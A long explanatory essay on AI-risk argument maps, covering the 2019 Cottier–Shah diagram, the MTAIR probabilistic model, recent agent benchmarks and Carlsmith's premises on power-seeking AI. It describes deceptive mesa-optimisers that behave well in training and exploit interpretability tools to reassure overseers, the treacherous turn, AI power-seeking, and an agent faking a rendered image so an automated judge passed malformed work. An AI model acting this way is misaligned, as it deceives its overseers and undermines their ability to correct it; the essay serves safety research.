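"Inconspicuous failure?" adds the claim that people would find the catastrophic failure of such a system overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. If they block one harmful plan, the system finds the nearest plan they forgot to block. It may also attempt the treacherous turn that Bostrom warned of. Trial and error would not work under those conditions, because people may be unable to recover from the first error they notice. They would instead need "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment" before launch. Cottier and Shah associate this line of thought most with the Machine Intelligence Research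 Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

A reader can leave this route at several points. Someone who expects AGI to arrive as a collection of specialised services, as Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence*, leaves at the first box. Someone else may accept that AGI will be an agent but think corrigibility has a "broad basin". On this view, a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseers repair its remaining flaws, so only a large error would be dangerous.

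### From "Creeping failure?" to feedback

"Creeping failure?" is the question of whether small problems could accumulate into a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence. Gradual change gives people time to notice problems and think about solutions, which favours the approach labelled "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go". This approach needs many opportunities for trial and error, so its supporters have to reject the hypothesis that AI ability will jump suddenly on the way to AGI or just after it. A broad basin for corrigibility would also help this approach.

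The same hypothesis contains the main reason to doubt the approach. People may have time to correct course but not use it, because at each step the profit from using more AI may outweigh the problems it causes. Society could then come to depend on a complicated system that can suddenly collapse or drift away from human values.

Both sides of this dispute have used rockets as an analogy. Cottier and Shah list MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* as reading on whether alignment needs much deeper insight into intelligence. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from spaceflight, arguing that engineers fit a rocket with sensors and thrusters that correct its course in flight instead of calculating the launch angle to a billionth of a degree. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect plan, but a weaker reply to the first route,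 because a rocket does not deceive its sensors as an AI might.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog develops the feedback approach under the name "putting up bumpers", after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would build many largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, including inspecting its internal workings and monitoring it after release.

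### Which beliefs favour which research

The diagram's main achievement was to connect each kind of research to the beliefs that make it sensible.

| Belief | Research it favours | What would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| The first AGI will be an agent whose failures are hard to see coming | near-proof-level assurance | AGI arriving as a collection of services |
| Current machine learning will not reach AGI | foundational research on intelligence | machine learning continuing to scale |
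| Alignment needs much deeper insight, whatever the route to AGI | foundational research on intelligence | ordinary engineering producing aligned systems |
| Current machine learning will reach AGI | safety work on today's systems | a change of paradigm |
| Progress is gradual and corrigibility has a broad basin | correcting course through feedback | a sudden jump in ability |

Foundational research appears twice in the diagram, for two different reasons, which is easy to miss in an ordinary argument about it. Two researchers can do the same work, each for one of these reasons, and a decade of success for machine learning should change the mind of only one of them.

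Cottier and Shah also noticed that the choice of research affects the evidence for the belief that motivated it. Each workable idea for making scaled-up machine learning safe gives researchers more reason to think that safe AGI can come from it.

### Objections in the comments

One commenter pointed out that the diagram covers only accidents with a technical cause, leaving out misuse and structural risks such as AI making nuclear war more likely. The commenter thought this limit was reasonable but wanted the post to state it more explicitly, because people often write "AI existential risk" when they mean only accidents. The authors replied that the scope partly reflected their personal interests, and that too little had been written about catastrophic misuse and structural risk for this kind of mapping to make much progress. They added that they were probably misjudging the field because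 there was a fair amount of writing they hadn't read.

The same commenter pointed out that the diagram also omits how careful AI developers will be, which is a more damaging gap. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records a 6 August 2019 interview in which Shah guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance of advanced AI not causing extinction by optimising against humans, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. According to the summary that the commenter cited, Shah reasoned partly that developers would fix safety problems properly because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter thought many people at MIRI expected superficial patches instead. Others would say that a developer bears only a small part of the harm of extinction and so has too little reason to be careful.

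This matters most for the feedback route, because even if correcting course is technically possible, whether people would do it depends on how developers behave. The authors agreed that it was "a real crux" and said others were already building larger models. One of these became the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which took the diagram as its starting point.

Another reader questioned the arrow from agentive AI to "humans are economically outcompeted" and suggested it should point instead to "target loading fails", the failure to make an AI behave as intended. The author who replied was no longer sure of the original reason, but the best guess was that AI systems which outcompete people are in some sense optimising against them, and that goal-directedness makes this worse. The author added that the connection to "target loading fails" was not strong enough to fit the diagram's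 "clutter budget".

That limit makes the diagram easier to read, but it means that a missing arrow may only mean the link was too weak to draw. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow is a strong claim of independence, so adding probabilities to the original diagram would turn every line omitted for neatness into such a claim. In October 2021 a reader began rebuilding the diagram in software for Bayesian networks and found that some arrows seemed to be missing. For example, a world with many good AI services should make it easier to correct course, but no arrow joined the two boxes. The reader stopped before assigning any numbers.

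A further comment was that if AGI is close, proof-level assurance may take too long, and safety work on existing systems may be the only option left, however strong the theoretical case for proofs. The authors replied that they had not tried to account fully for timelines and had not designed the diagram to tell people what to work on.

### Scaling machine learning

Seven years of AI progress have produced evidence on some of the hypotheses. The evidence nearly settles a few of them and shows that others were worded in a way that combined several questions.

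"ML scales to AGI?" is the question of whether the machine learning of 2019 could reach general human level without fundamental changes in its assumptions or methods. Paid work is a demanding test of this. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it.

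The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better test conditions explain part of the early rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than thirty professional applications. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit had risen considerably, and the three models in the July update scored from 6.3% to 15.8%, so most of the improvement probably comes from the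 models.

This is strong evidence that machine learning scales much further than many people expected in 2019. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, so it does not meet the diagram's definition of AGI. Brand and Burnham also note that each brief contains everything the agent needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. They conclude that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

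The phrase "fundamental changes" is harder to apply. Today's leading systems are still trained neural networks, but they reason at length, use tools and run for hours. Whether that is the 2019 paradigm scaled up or a new one is largely a matter of labels, and no benchmark will settle it. Cottier and Shah anticipated this problem and thought it more important to ask how much current safety work will apply to the most dangerous systems. That question is still open. Progress so far weakens one reason for foundational research, the doubt that machine learning would get this far. It weakens the other reason much less, because a company can sell a model's output without understanding how the model produces it.

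### Gradual progress and visible failures

The feedback route depends on progress without sudden jumps. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based work tasks using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI mostly improves continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. This is evidence against "Discontinuity to AGI?", at least for this kind of work, but it doesn't directly bear on whether there would be a jump after AGI.

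Whether progress is discontinuous may also be the wrong test, because the ability to correct course depends on how fast progress is compared with the response. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from about 4% in February 2026 to 41.3% in November, with intermediate results along the way. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule benefits little from gradual progress if that much of it happens in nine months.

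People also have to notice the failures. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and tuned it on earlier models, where it matched the human evaluators. On newer models it passed too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when humans passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file. This failure was small and harmless, and careful inspection could expose it, so it doesn't establish the hypothesis "Inconspicuous failure?". But the judge's results show that a feedback system calibrated on one generation of models can fail on the next.

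### Agents

The answer to "Incentive for agentive AGI?" is now fairly clearly yes, at least in the everyday sense of "agent". Companies build and sell systems that take a goal, plan, use software and check the result. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists economic value first among the usual reasons for expecting goal-directed AI, though she disputes the overall argument.

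The question "Agentive AGI?" was badly posed, because a system can be some of "unitary", "unbounded" and "goal-directed" without being all three. An agent on the Remote Labor Index pursues a goal for up to 24 hours, on a budget of $50 or $150, and then hands over its work. It is goal-directed within the project but far from unbounded. Cottier and Shah's definition of "goal-directed" has a similar problem, because it combines coping with new circumstances, which these agents increasingly do, with acquiring power and resources, which a freelance project barely tests. The incorrigible superintelligence on the first route would have to acquire power and resources. Whether training produces a system that does so depends on the goals that models learn, which the Modeling Transformative AI Risks map treats in more detail.

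So the commercial success of agents is weaker evidence for the first route than it seems. It confirms that developers want systems that finish long tasks, but not that they want systems with open-ended ambitions of their own. Such systems would have to arise by accident.

### Modular systems

"Modularity over integration?" is the question of whether a collection of separate AI systems is more capable than a single integrated one with the same resources. Specialised modules might each be better at their own job, but they lose something whenever they pass information to one another.

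The record since 2019 favours training one general model over combining separately trained modules. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, presents a single general model as the state of the art on nearly all tested benchmarks, in areas including software engineering, vision and scientific research. Brand and Burnham illustrate a drawback of modules with some early agents on the Remote Labor Index, which used a separate Google model, Veo, to make videos and produced work with Veo's weaknesses, such as garbled text.

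In practice, the same models often work in teams. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parallel subagents among the features of the new models. The Center for AI Safety got better results by adding a critic, a second agent that inspects the first one's work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. But the loop also lets agents make use of extra money, so the result isn't a fair comparison at equal resources, and the original question, strictly interpreted, remains unanswered.

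The diagram's distinction between integrated and modular systems has also become less useful. When one general model plays both worker and critic, the system is integrated in its training and modular in its operation, and the diagram has no box for that combination. A related hypothesis, that AI would continue to lack broad abilities, long-term goals and persistence, also no longer has a single answer. The prediction about broad abilities failed, while the one about long-term goals is still open.

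For the first route, the number of parts matters less than whether they pursue a common goal. Drexler's services were reassuring because each would do a limited job for a human customer. A hundred copies of one model working towards the same objective could still behave like a single agent, however modular the system was.

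## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks map

Cottier and Shah's diagram had no numbers and little room for the arguments behind each hypothesis. In July 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project began publishing a much larger map that builds on the diagram, using software that can calculate with probabilities the user enters. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) collects the eight posts that explain the map. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022.

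The project began under the name "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Team members from outside the laboratory volunteered during that year, after which most of them received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the work. Ben Cottier, an author of the map's predecessor, the 2019 diagram, also joined.

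In the first of two planned phases, the team would map the main hypotheses and disagreements qualitatively, based on published arguments and comments from researchers. In the second, experts would estimate probabilities for the nodes. The software would then use Monte Carlo simulation, running the map many times with values drawn at random from those estimates and counting how often each outcome occurred. Users could replace the experts' estimates with their own.

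### Modules, aliases and gates

The map is too big to read as a single diagram, so most boxes on its top level are modules that open into their own diagrams. These contain nodes for hypotheses and quantities, and small squares for AND, OR and NOT. For example, the people overseeing an unsafe AI will hold back its release only if they know it is unsafe AND manage to coordinate. Since the map represents failure, the team turned this into an OR, so the overseers fail if they miss the danger OR can't coordinate.

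An alias is a linked copy of a node that appears in another module. If a user changes the original, every copy changes too. Because the copies all represent one belief, the software doesn't treat them as independent. The repeated boxes in ASI-PATH are different, since the letter X under three branches stood for three separate sets of failures.

Analytica draws a two-headed arrow between two modules if one contains an alias from the other, even when influence runs only one way. The top level therefore seems to contain loops that don't exist.

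### From five inputs to two outputs

Five modules supply the main inputs: hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI, the race to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. The team defines HLMI as machines that, alone or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do, or can quickly learn to do it.

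The modules in the middle of the map cover how HLMI might arrive, how fast AI would advance afterwards (takeoff), whether training produces systems with goals of their own, and whether safety research programmes succeed. They feed a node for misaligned HLMI, which requires that HLMI arrives, that nobody aligns it beforehand, and that people can't correct course afterwards. The last two conditions come from the two main routes in the 2019 diagram.

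The two outputs are "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", in which somebody or something gains a decisive strategic advantage, and "Loss of Control", in which nobody does. Loss of control takes three forms.

| Outcome | Decisive strategic advantage? | Technical misalignment? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI | yes | not always | the leading project chooses to take power |
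| Slow-rolling catastrophe | no | yes | society depends on AI; the AIs' targets drift from what people want |
| Correlated automation failure | no | yes | society depends on AI; the AIs seek influence |
| "Extreme Moloch" | no | no | competition destroys most of what people value |

The first label is misleading because that output also includes cases where the owners of a technically well-behaved AI use it to cause an existential catastrophe. Including misuse is an improvement on the 2019 diagram, which left it out, but the map covers it with a single node about the motives of the people on the leading project.

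The team considered the loss-of-control part too binary. It leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where only some HLMI systems are aligned. All the outputs are points of no return, after which catastrophe is very likely. The map doesn't trace how people would then die or lose their future. Chin's later flowchart of sudden loss of control describes that stage.

### When HLMI arrives, and by what route

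The estimate of when HLMI will arrive starts with hardware. The computing power available to a project equals its budget divided by the price of computation. The price falls at its historical pace until some uncertain year and then at a new rate, and each year there is a chance that it stops falling. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021 and follows the recent upward trend for a while, then grows with the world economy. A race between companies raises the budget to the share of world output that technology firms spend on research and development. A large government project raises the budget to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, as in the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

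The team then considers seven routes:

- simulated evolution
- current deep learning with ordinary improvements
- a hybrid of statistical learning and symbolic rules
- designs based on cognitive science
- brain emulation
- "neuromorphic" designs that borrow the brain's low-level workings
- any other method

In general, a route to HLMI succeeds once both its hardware and its software are ready. The map combines the routes with an OR gate, so HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds.

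Both kinds of gate distort the estimated date. If each route's estimated date contains a random error, the earliest one is probably too early. Within a route, the estimated date for the last requirement to be met is probably too late. The team recognised both biases but didn't know which was larger and corrected for neither.

For deep learning, the amount of hardware needed is a weighted average of five "anchors". The first four come from a draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the team added the fifth.

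| Anchor | Computation needed to train HLMI |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | what a brain performs from birth to age 18, times a factor for the head start that evolution gives newborns |
| Evolution | what all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans, plus the cost of simulating their surroundings, adjusted for luck and for the speed of human engineers |
| Human genome | enough to train a system with as many parameters as the genome has bytes |
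| Neural network | enough to train a network that uses about as much computation as a brain |
| Capability trend | the level at which current systems' benchmark scores would reach human level |

People with opposite views can use the same model by weighting the anchors differently. Someone who expects HLMI soon after computers match the brain puts most of the weight on the lifetime anchor. A sceptic about deep learning can put most of the weight on the evolution anchor and also assume that evolution was astronomically lucky to produce human intelligence. They can also accept the "hard paths hypothesis", which holds that few environments select straightforwardly for general intelligence, so developers would struggle to find suitable training data.

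Three of the anchors depend on how much more training a longer task requires. The default assumption is that training grows in proportion to task length, but the team gives a counterexample. Writing a 1,000-page book takes about 100 times as long as writing a 10-page one, yet learning to write it presumably doesn't take 100 times as much training. If training grows more slowly than task length, those anchors are too high and HLMI should arrive sooner. The team did not know how to model this case.

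One reader suggested adding a route in which developers record human brain activity and train a network to imitate it. Eth replied that "other methods" technically covers this, but conceded that the model handles combinations of its listed routes badly. The estimate for "other methods" is very crude, based on six methods in the 65 years since 1956, or roughly a 9% chance of a new one each year.

### A forecast from past projects

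The team also planned to estimate the date without looking at AI at all, by comparing HLMI with other ambitious scientific projects. The chance of success in a given year is

$$P = \frac{1}{Y + m}$$

where *Y* is the number of years people have tried without success, and *m* reflects how long such projects usually take. With this formula, the chance that a project is still unfinished after *N* years is *m*/(*m* + *N*), so half of all projects would succeed within *m* years.

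The team's example uses nuclear energy (about 8 years of serious work), the internet (about 30) and a cure for cancer (about 50, without success). That is two successes in 88 years, or one every 44 years, so *m* is 44. If serious work on HLMI began in 1956, its chance of arriving in 2022 was 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9%. Extending the calculation gives a 21% chance by the end of 2050.

The choice of projects has a fairly small effect on the estimate. Dropping cancer from the list cuts *m* to 19 and raises the figure for 2050 only to 26%, because the long wait since 1956 dominates both results. The more serious problem is that the formula counts every year without HLMI as a failure, whatever progress was made. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but the formula would slightly lower the estimate for the following year because HLMI has not arrived. Other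 methods in the map can account for such progress, so the result depends heavily on how much weight a user gives each method.

### Takeoff

Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, divide takeoff into four questions and show the answers given under four well-known positions, including those of AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson.

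| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Will ability jump suddenly around HLMI, without self-improvement? | yes | no | no | no |
| How fast will the economy grow? | ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | ever faster, after doublings of about a year | doubles in weeks to months | doubles in years or longer |
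| Will many projects have comparable HLMI? | no | yes | yes | yes |

The table separates claims that people often conflate. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but only Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump around HLMI, and that difference affects whether one project ends up far ahead.

If hardware is the last thing missing, a jump in capability depends on whether slightly more computing power makes a system much more capable. If software is the last thing missing, the final step may be a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. Brain emulation is the most likely example, because an emulation that is 99% complete presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a complete one. Without a missing gear, the final step may be very large if only two breakthroughs remain, but is probably small if a hundred do.

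An intelligence explosion through better software requires that improvements do not rapidly become harder, that intelligence has no ceiling just above human level, and that progress is limited mainly by the researchers' intelligence, not by physical processes that can't be sped up. In a separate hardware path, HLMI systems design better chips that run more HLMI systems.

Martin and Eth acknowledge a gap between these two paths, since software and hardware might each improve too slowly to sustain an explosion alone but fast enough to sustain one together. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of research effort by AIs makes the software 0.6 doublings more efficient and increases the hardware by 0.6 doublings. Neither is enough to double the effort again, but together they add 1.2 doublings, so every round is larger than the last. An OR gate that tests each path separately would wrongly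 show no explosion in this case.

The yes-or-no node for an explosion also leaves out an important case, identified in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which growth is faster than exponential but never vertical. The team defines an explosion as progress that becomes almost vertical over a large range. If there is no explosion in the map, the economy switches to a new, steady rate of exponential growth.

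If AI's first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to two years, and growth becomes vertical at that point. If the doublings instead take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each is still faster than the last, but the total time increases without limit, so growth never becomes vertical. A user who expects the second pattern has no obvious answer to give.

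*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also shows that growth can become vertical only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. This makes the third of MTAIR's conditions especially important, since a training run or a new chip factory takes time however capable its designers are. Martin and Eth had already marked that condition's node as needing more detail.

The map's most basic simplification is to treat intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. In one of the project's examples, a larger language model improves from 99% to 99.9% on a prediction test, exactly on trend, but becomes enormously more useful. It can now plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run companies instead of only writing news articles. Almost all the evidence available in 2021 concerned test scores like these. Tests on paid work, such as the Remote Labor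 Index, now come much closer to measuring usefulness.

The speed of takeoff affects whether the leading project can dominate everyone else. The team's simplest test is whether a project could outgrow the rest of the world before its rivals caught up. A project that starts with 1% of world output would need about 6.6 doublings to exceed half of the total if the other 99% stood still. A one-year lead is enough if the project doubles every month, since this takes about seven months, but a project that doubles every year needs a lead of more than six years. The team treats this as an upper limit on the advantage required, because people have gained power with fewer resources. Hitler, for example, took over Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, without first owning half the economy.

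### Following one belief through the map

One question on the map is whether small improvements in intelligence are easy to make at around human level. The evidence comes from human evolution, machine learning, human culture, the history of AI, and the brain. For example, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, may have much the same structure throughout, which would suggest a simple underlying algorithm that developers could find and scale up.

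The software combines the clues using a naive Bayes classifier, which uses estimates of how likely each clue would be if improvements were easy and if they were hard. Suppose the two cases are equally likely at first, and a uniform neocortex has a probability of 60% if improvements are easy and 30% if they are hard. Learning that the neocortex is uniform then raises the probability of "easy" from 50% to 67%. This method separates whether a clue is true, which neuroscientists can investigate, from whether it is evidence about AI, which is usually much less certain.

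"Naive" refers to the assumption that the clues are independent once we know whether improvements are easy. The small size of the human genome is another clue that the brain has a simple design. If this clue is as strong as the first and fully independent of it, the two together raise the probability to 80%. If both are signs of the same fact, the probability should stay at 67%.

Easy improvements make a sudden jump more likely, because fewer breakthroughs probably remain. A jump makes it more likely that one project is far ahead, which makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. For this example, suppose the chance of a jump is 40% if improvements are easy and 10% if they are hard. Suppose also that the chance that one project is far ahead is 90% after a jump and 30% otherwise, and that the chance of a decisive advantage is 50% if one project is far ahead and 10% if not.

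| Node | Before the clue | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements are easy | 50% | 67% |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | 25% | 30% |
| One project is far ahead | 45% | 48% |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 28% | 29% |

A 17-point change at the start shrinks to about one point by the end, and catastrophe still requires the leading project to be misaligned. Long chains of uncertain arrows weaken evidence like this. But the real map has several routes from the same belief. Easy improvements also bring HLMI forward, help a rich project gain more from extra hardware, and speed up economic growth. The belief could therefore matter much more in the full map than along this one path, which is a good reason to use software for the calculation.

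A commenter found a problem with one of the clues, which is whether machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". The wording doesn't specify whether this means today's methods or future ones. Someone who considers today's methods a dead end but expects one future insight to bring very rapid progress would answer "no", and the map would count that answer as evidence against a sudden jump. The team mostly agreed and pointed to the later modules, which allow for a small number of remaining breakthroughs. But the estimate of remaining breakthroughs depends partly on the same belief about easy improvements, so the original answer still pushes the result in the wrong direction.

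### Arrows of inference

The team describes the map as "not a causal model per se". Some arrows represent causes and others only lines of evidence, but the diagram doesn't mark which are which.

One arrow in the takeoff module runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed. Causation runs the other way, but the arrow makes sense as an inference, because if we learned that HLMI was two years away, we should conclude that few breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth warn readers that this step may feel backwards.

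The map's link from HLMI's arrival date to the number of breakthroughs misleads people who use the map to choose a policy, which was one of the project's aims. Suppose a treaty delays HLMI by ten years. A user who enters the later date will see the estimated number of breakthroughs go up and the chance of a sudden jump go down, even though the treaty hasn't made the technical problem any harder. A modeller could fix this by splitting the date node into the date HLMI would arrive without a treaty, which is evidence about breakthroughs, and the actual date, which determines how long safety researchers have. Modellers need to check every arrow downstream of a proposed policy for the same problem.

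### Racing without feedback

The map is also a directed acyclic graph, so no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. "Race to HLMI" is an input that raises budgets, speeds up work on algorithms, encourages secrecy and makes the leading projects more likely to absorb or eliminate the others. None of these effects can change the race in turn. The map therefore can't show the other companies giving up or trying harder when one pulls far ahead, or governments slowing everyone down after an accident.

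The team admits that the map "doesn't handle feedback loops well" and names two that the map omits. In the first, AI could raise economic growth before HLMI arrives, which would increase the budget for more AI. In the second, hardware spending and hardware prices affect each other. The intelligence explosion, which is a feedback loop by definition, appears only as a yes-or-no node, so whoever answers it has to work through the loop themselves.

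The same is true of racing. An expert who thinks a scare would ease the race can enter a lower probability of racing, and one who expects rivals to panic can enter a higher one. The map can then give a reasonable total, but a single probability doesn't show how each expert thinks governments and companies would react. Because the project aims to show where people disagree, this omission matters more than a small error in the total. Other researchers have since drawn racing as a causal loop diagram, which shows those reactions explicitly.

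### What training teaches models to seek

The mesa-optimisation module covers goals that training produces by accident. Its argument comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that learns to solve mazes. In training, every door is red, including the exit. The AI may become excellent at finding red doors without having the goal of getting out, and nobody will notice until it is put in a maze whose exit is a different colour.

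The module reaches an "inner alignment failure" if four things are true, each given the ones before:

1. HLMI contains a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal.
2. That goal matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is serious enough to make the HLMI unsafe.
4. People fail to stop its release.

Much of the module concerns the difference between two ways a system can behave well in training, which Cottier compares to two employees on a trial period. One has come to value hard work for its own sake (internalisation). The other works hard because they have understood what the company wants (modelling). This second employee may sincerely want to be what the company wants, like a corrigible system, or may only want the permanent job and plan to slack off afterwards, like a deceptive one.

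The counting argument for expecting deception is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to behave well until training ends, while a corrigible system has to aim at the trainers' objective in particular. But a deceptive system also has to care about what happens after the current round of training and know that it is being trained. The map includes research that might help, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. These tools can even do harm, because a deceptive system could exploit their weaknesses and falsely reassure its overseers.

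In 2021, Cottier described the empirical evidence of mesa-optimisation as "scant". The examples from machine learning were open to dispute. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, yet it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. It was uncertain whether GPT-3 met the definition of a mesa-optimiser. In meta-learning, researchers deliberately train a system to learn, so its success is weak evidence of whether such systems arise by accident.

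A model's behaviour in training may not reveal whether the model is deceptive. A system whose final goal is a high score would try to please the grader, and so would one that aims for a high score only to survive training and pursue a different goal later.

The module also has a gap, because it checks only whether a system's goal matches the objective used in training. If that objective is the grader's approval, a model whose goal really is the grader's approval passes the test, even though it could act against its developers whenever the grader rewards the wrong thing. The wider map covers badly chosen objectives elsewhere, under "outer alignment". But this splits a single behaviour between two modules, and a user could count it in both or in neither.

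One of the module's nodes, "Training task is generic", is based on the idea that general training selects for systems that search for solutions, because they adapt better than collections of narrow skills. Cottier's example of a generic task is predicting text. A similar argument applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. If a model trains in many environments, strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward, have an advantage. The broad training that makes a model useful may therefore also give it a general-purpose goal. Developers could test this by varying the range of training environments.

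The team published the map before finishing the module on whether HLMI would be a goal-directed agent. That module feeds the influence-seeking node, which feeds both final outputs. This was a large gap, because "Agentive AGI?" had been one of the central questions of the 2019 diagram.

### How much of the map has numbers

The published posts contain many formulas and sample figures, but most belong to the module on when HLMI will arrive. For the other modules, the team often described what it planned to add. For instance, it had not settled on a definition of a "fundamental breakthrough", although the chance of a sudden jump depends on how many such breakthroughs remain. It also had only approximate models of how the safety research programmes would reduce risk.

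A team member told a reader who wanted an interactive version that people could already enter their own numbers in the software and get updated results, and that the team had built a dashboard for this. The team had not yet shown the dashboard publicly, and many node descriptions were still blank. Another reader later asked for a legible copy of the full graph, having found none in the posts or the summary report, which suggests that few outsiders had been able to test the map.

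Manheim (2021), in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, reports that the team had tried its methods for questioning experts only on itself. It had decided to begin with concepts, because experts who use a word differently can't usefully answer the same question. For example, one expert might give an 80% chance that "mesa-optimisers" will emerge, counting any system that searches for solutions, while another gives 20%, counting only systems with long-term plans. The average, 50%, is not a meaningful estimate for either definition. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis on AI risk modelling, makes the same objection to averaging estimates from experts who have different implicit models.

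The team used pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them however seems useful, and explains the choices aloud. The expert can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups. This can show that two people disagree about what a concept covers before anyone asks them for a probability. Manheim had found no way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion, which is a serious obstacle because the map needs numbers.

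The plan also included meta-uncertainty, meaning doubts about the estimates themselves. Long-term forecasts may be unreliable, the team may have drawn the map wrongly, or an important possibility may be missing. The model would represent an expert's confidence as a spread of probabilities instead of one figure. An expert who answers "30%, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 70%" would affect the result differently from one who is sure of 30%.

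Six months later, the summary report's abstract described the software as an "initial" version that "can incorporate probability estimates", but gave no probability of catastrophe. It is unclear whether anyone ever filled in the whole map with expert estimates. Numerical work continued within the project, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents a 2023 model that builds on the original map.

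The amount of manual work was probably one reason for the slow progress. The *Preface* to the same thesis, which aims to automate MTAIR's approach, credits the team with showing that formal models of AI risk arguments are possible, "even if arduously manual". One admirer of the 2021 posts thought they had received too little attention because they were long and dense and mostly summarised other people's arguments. The same features make the map useful as a reference, but somebody has to revise the nodes by hand for every new argument about AI.

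## Turning an argument map into a probability

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the MTAIR team's 2023 model, which is much smaller than the team's 2021 map. The model has about 150 objects and covers a single argument by Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It runs in a web browser, where users set six probabilities with sliders and see what they imply.

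The team hoped that a shared model would help people who disagree about AI risk talk to each other. The precedent was a model comparing options for old oil platforms off the Californian coast, after which 20 of 22 feuding organisations agreed on a plan. Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, contain no decisions, so two people can use the AI model to find where they disagree, but not to find a policy they might both accept.

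### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and understand reasonably well what they could do with more power. He calls systems with these three properties APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Since power helps with most objectives, an APS system whose objectives differ from what its builders intended may try to take power from people.

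All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
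| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

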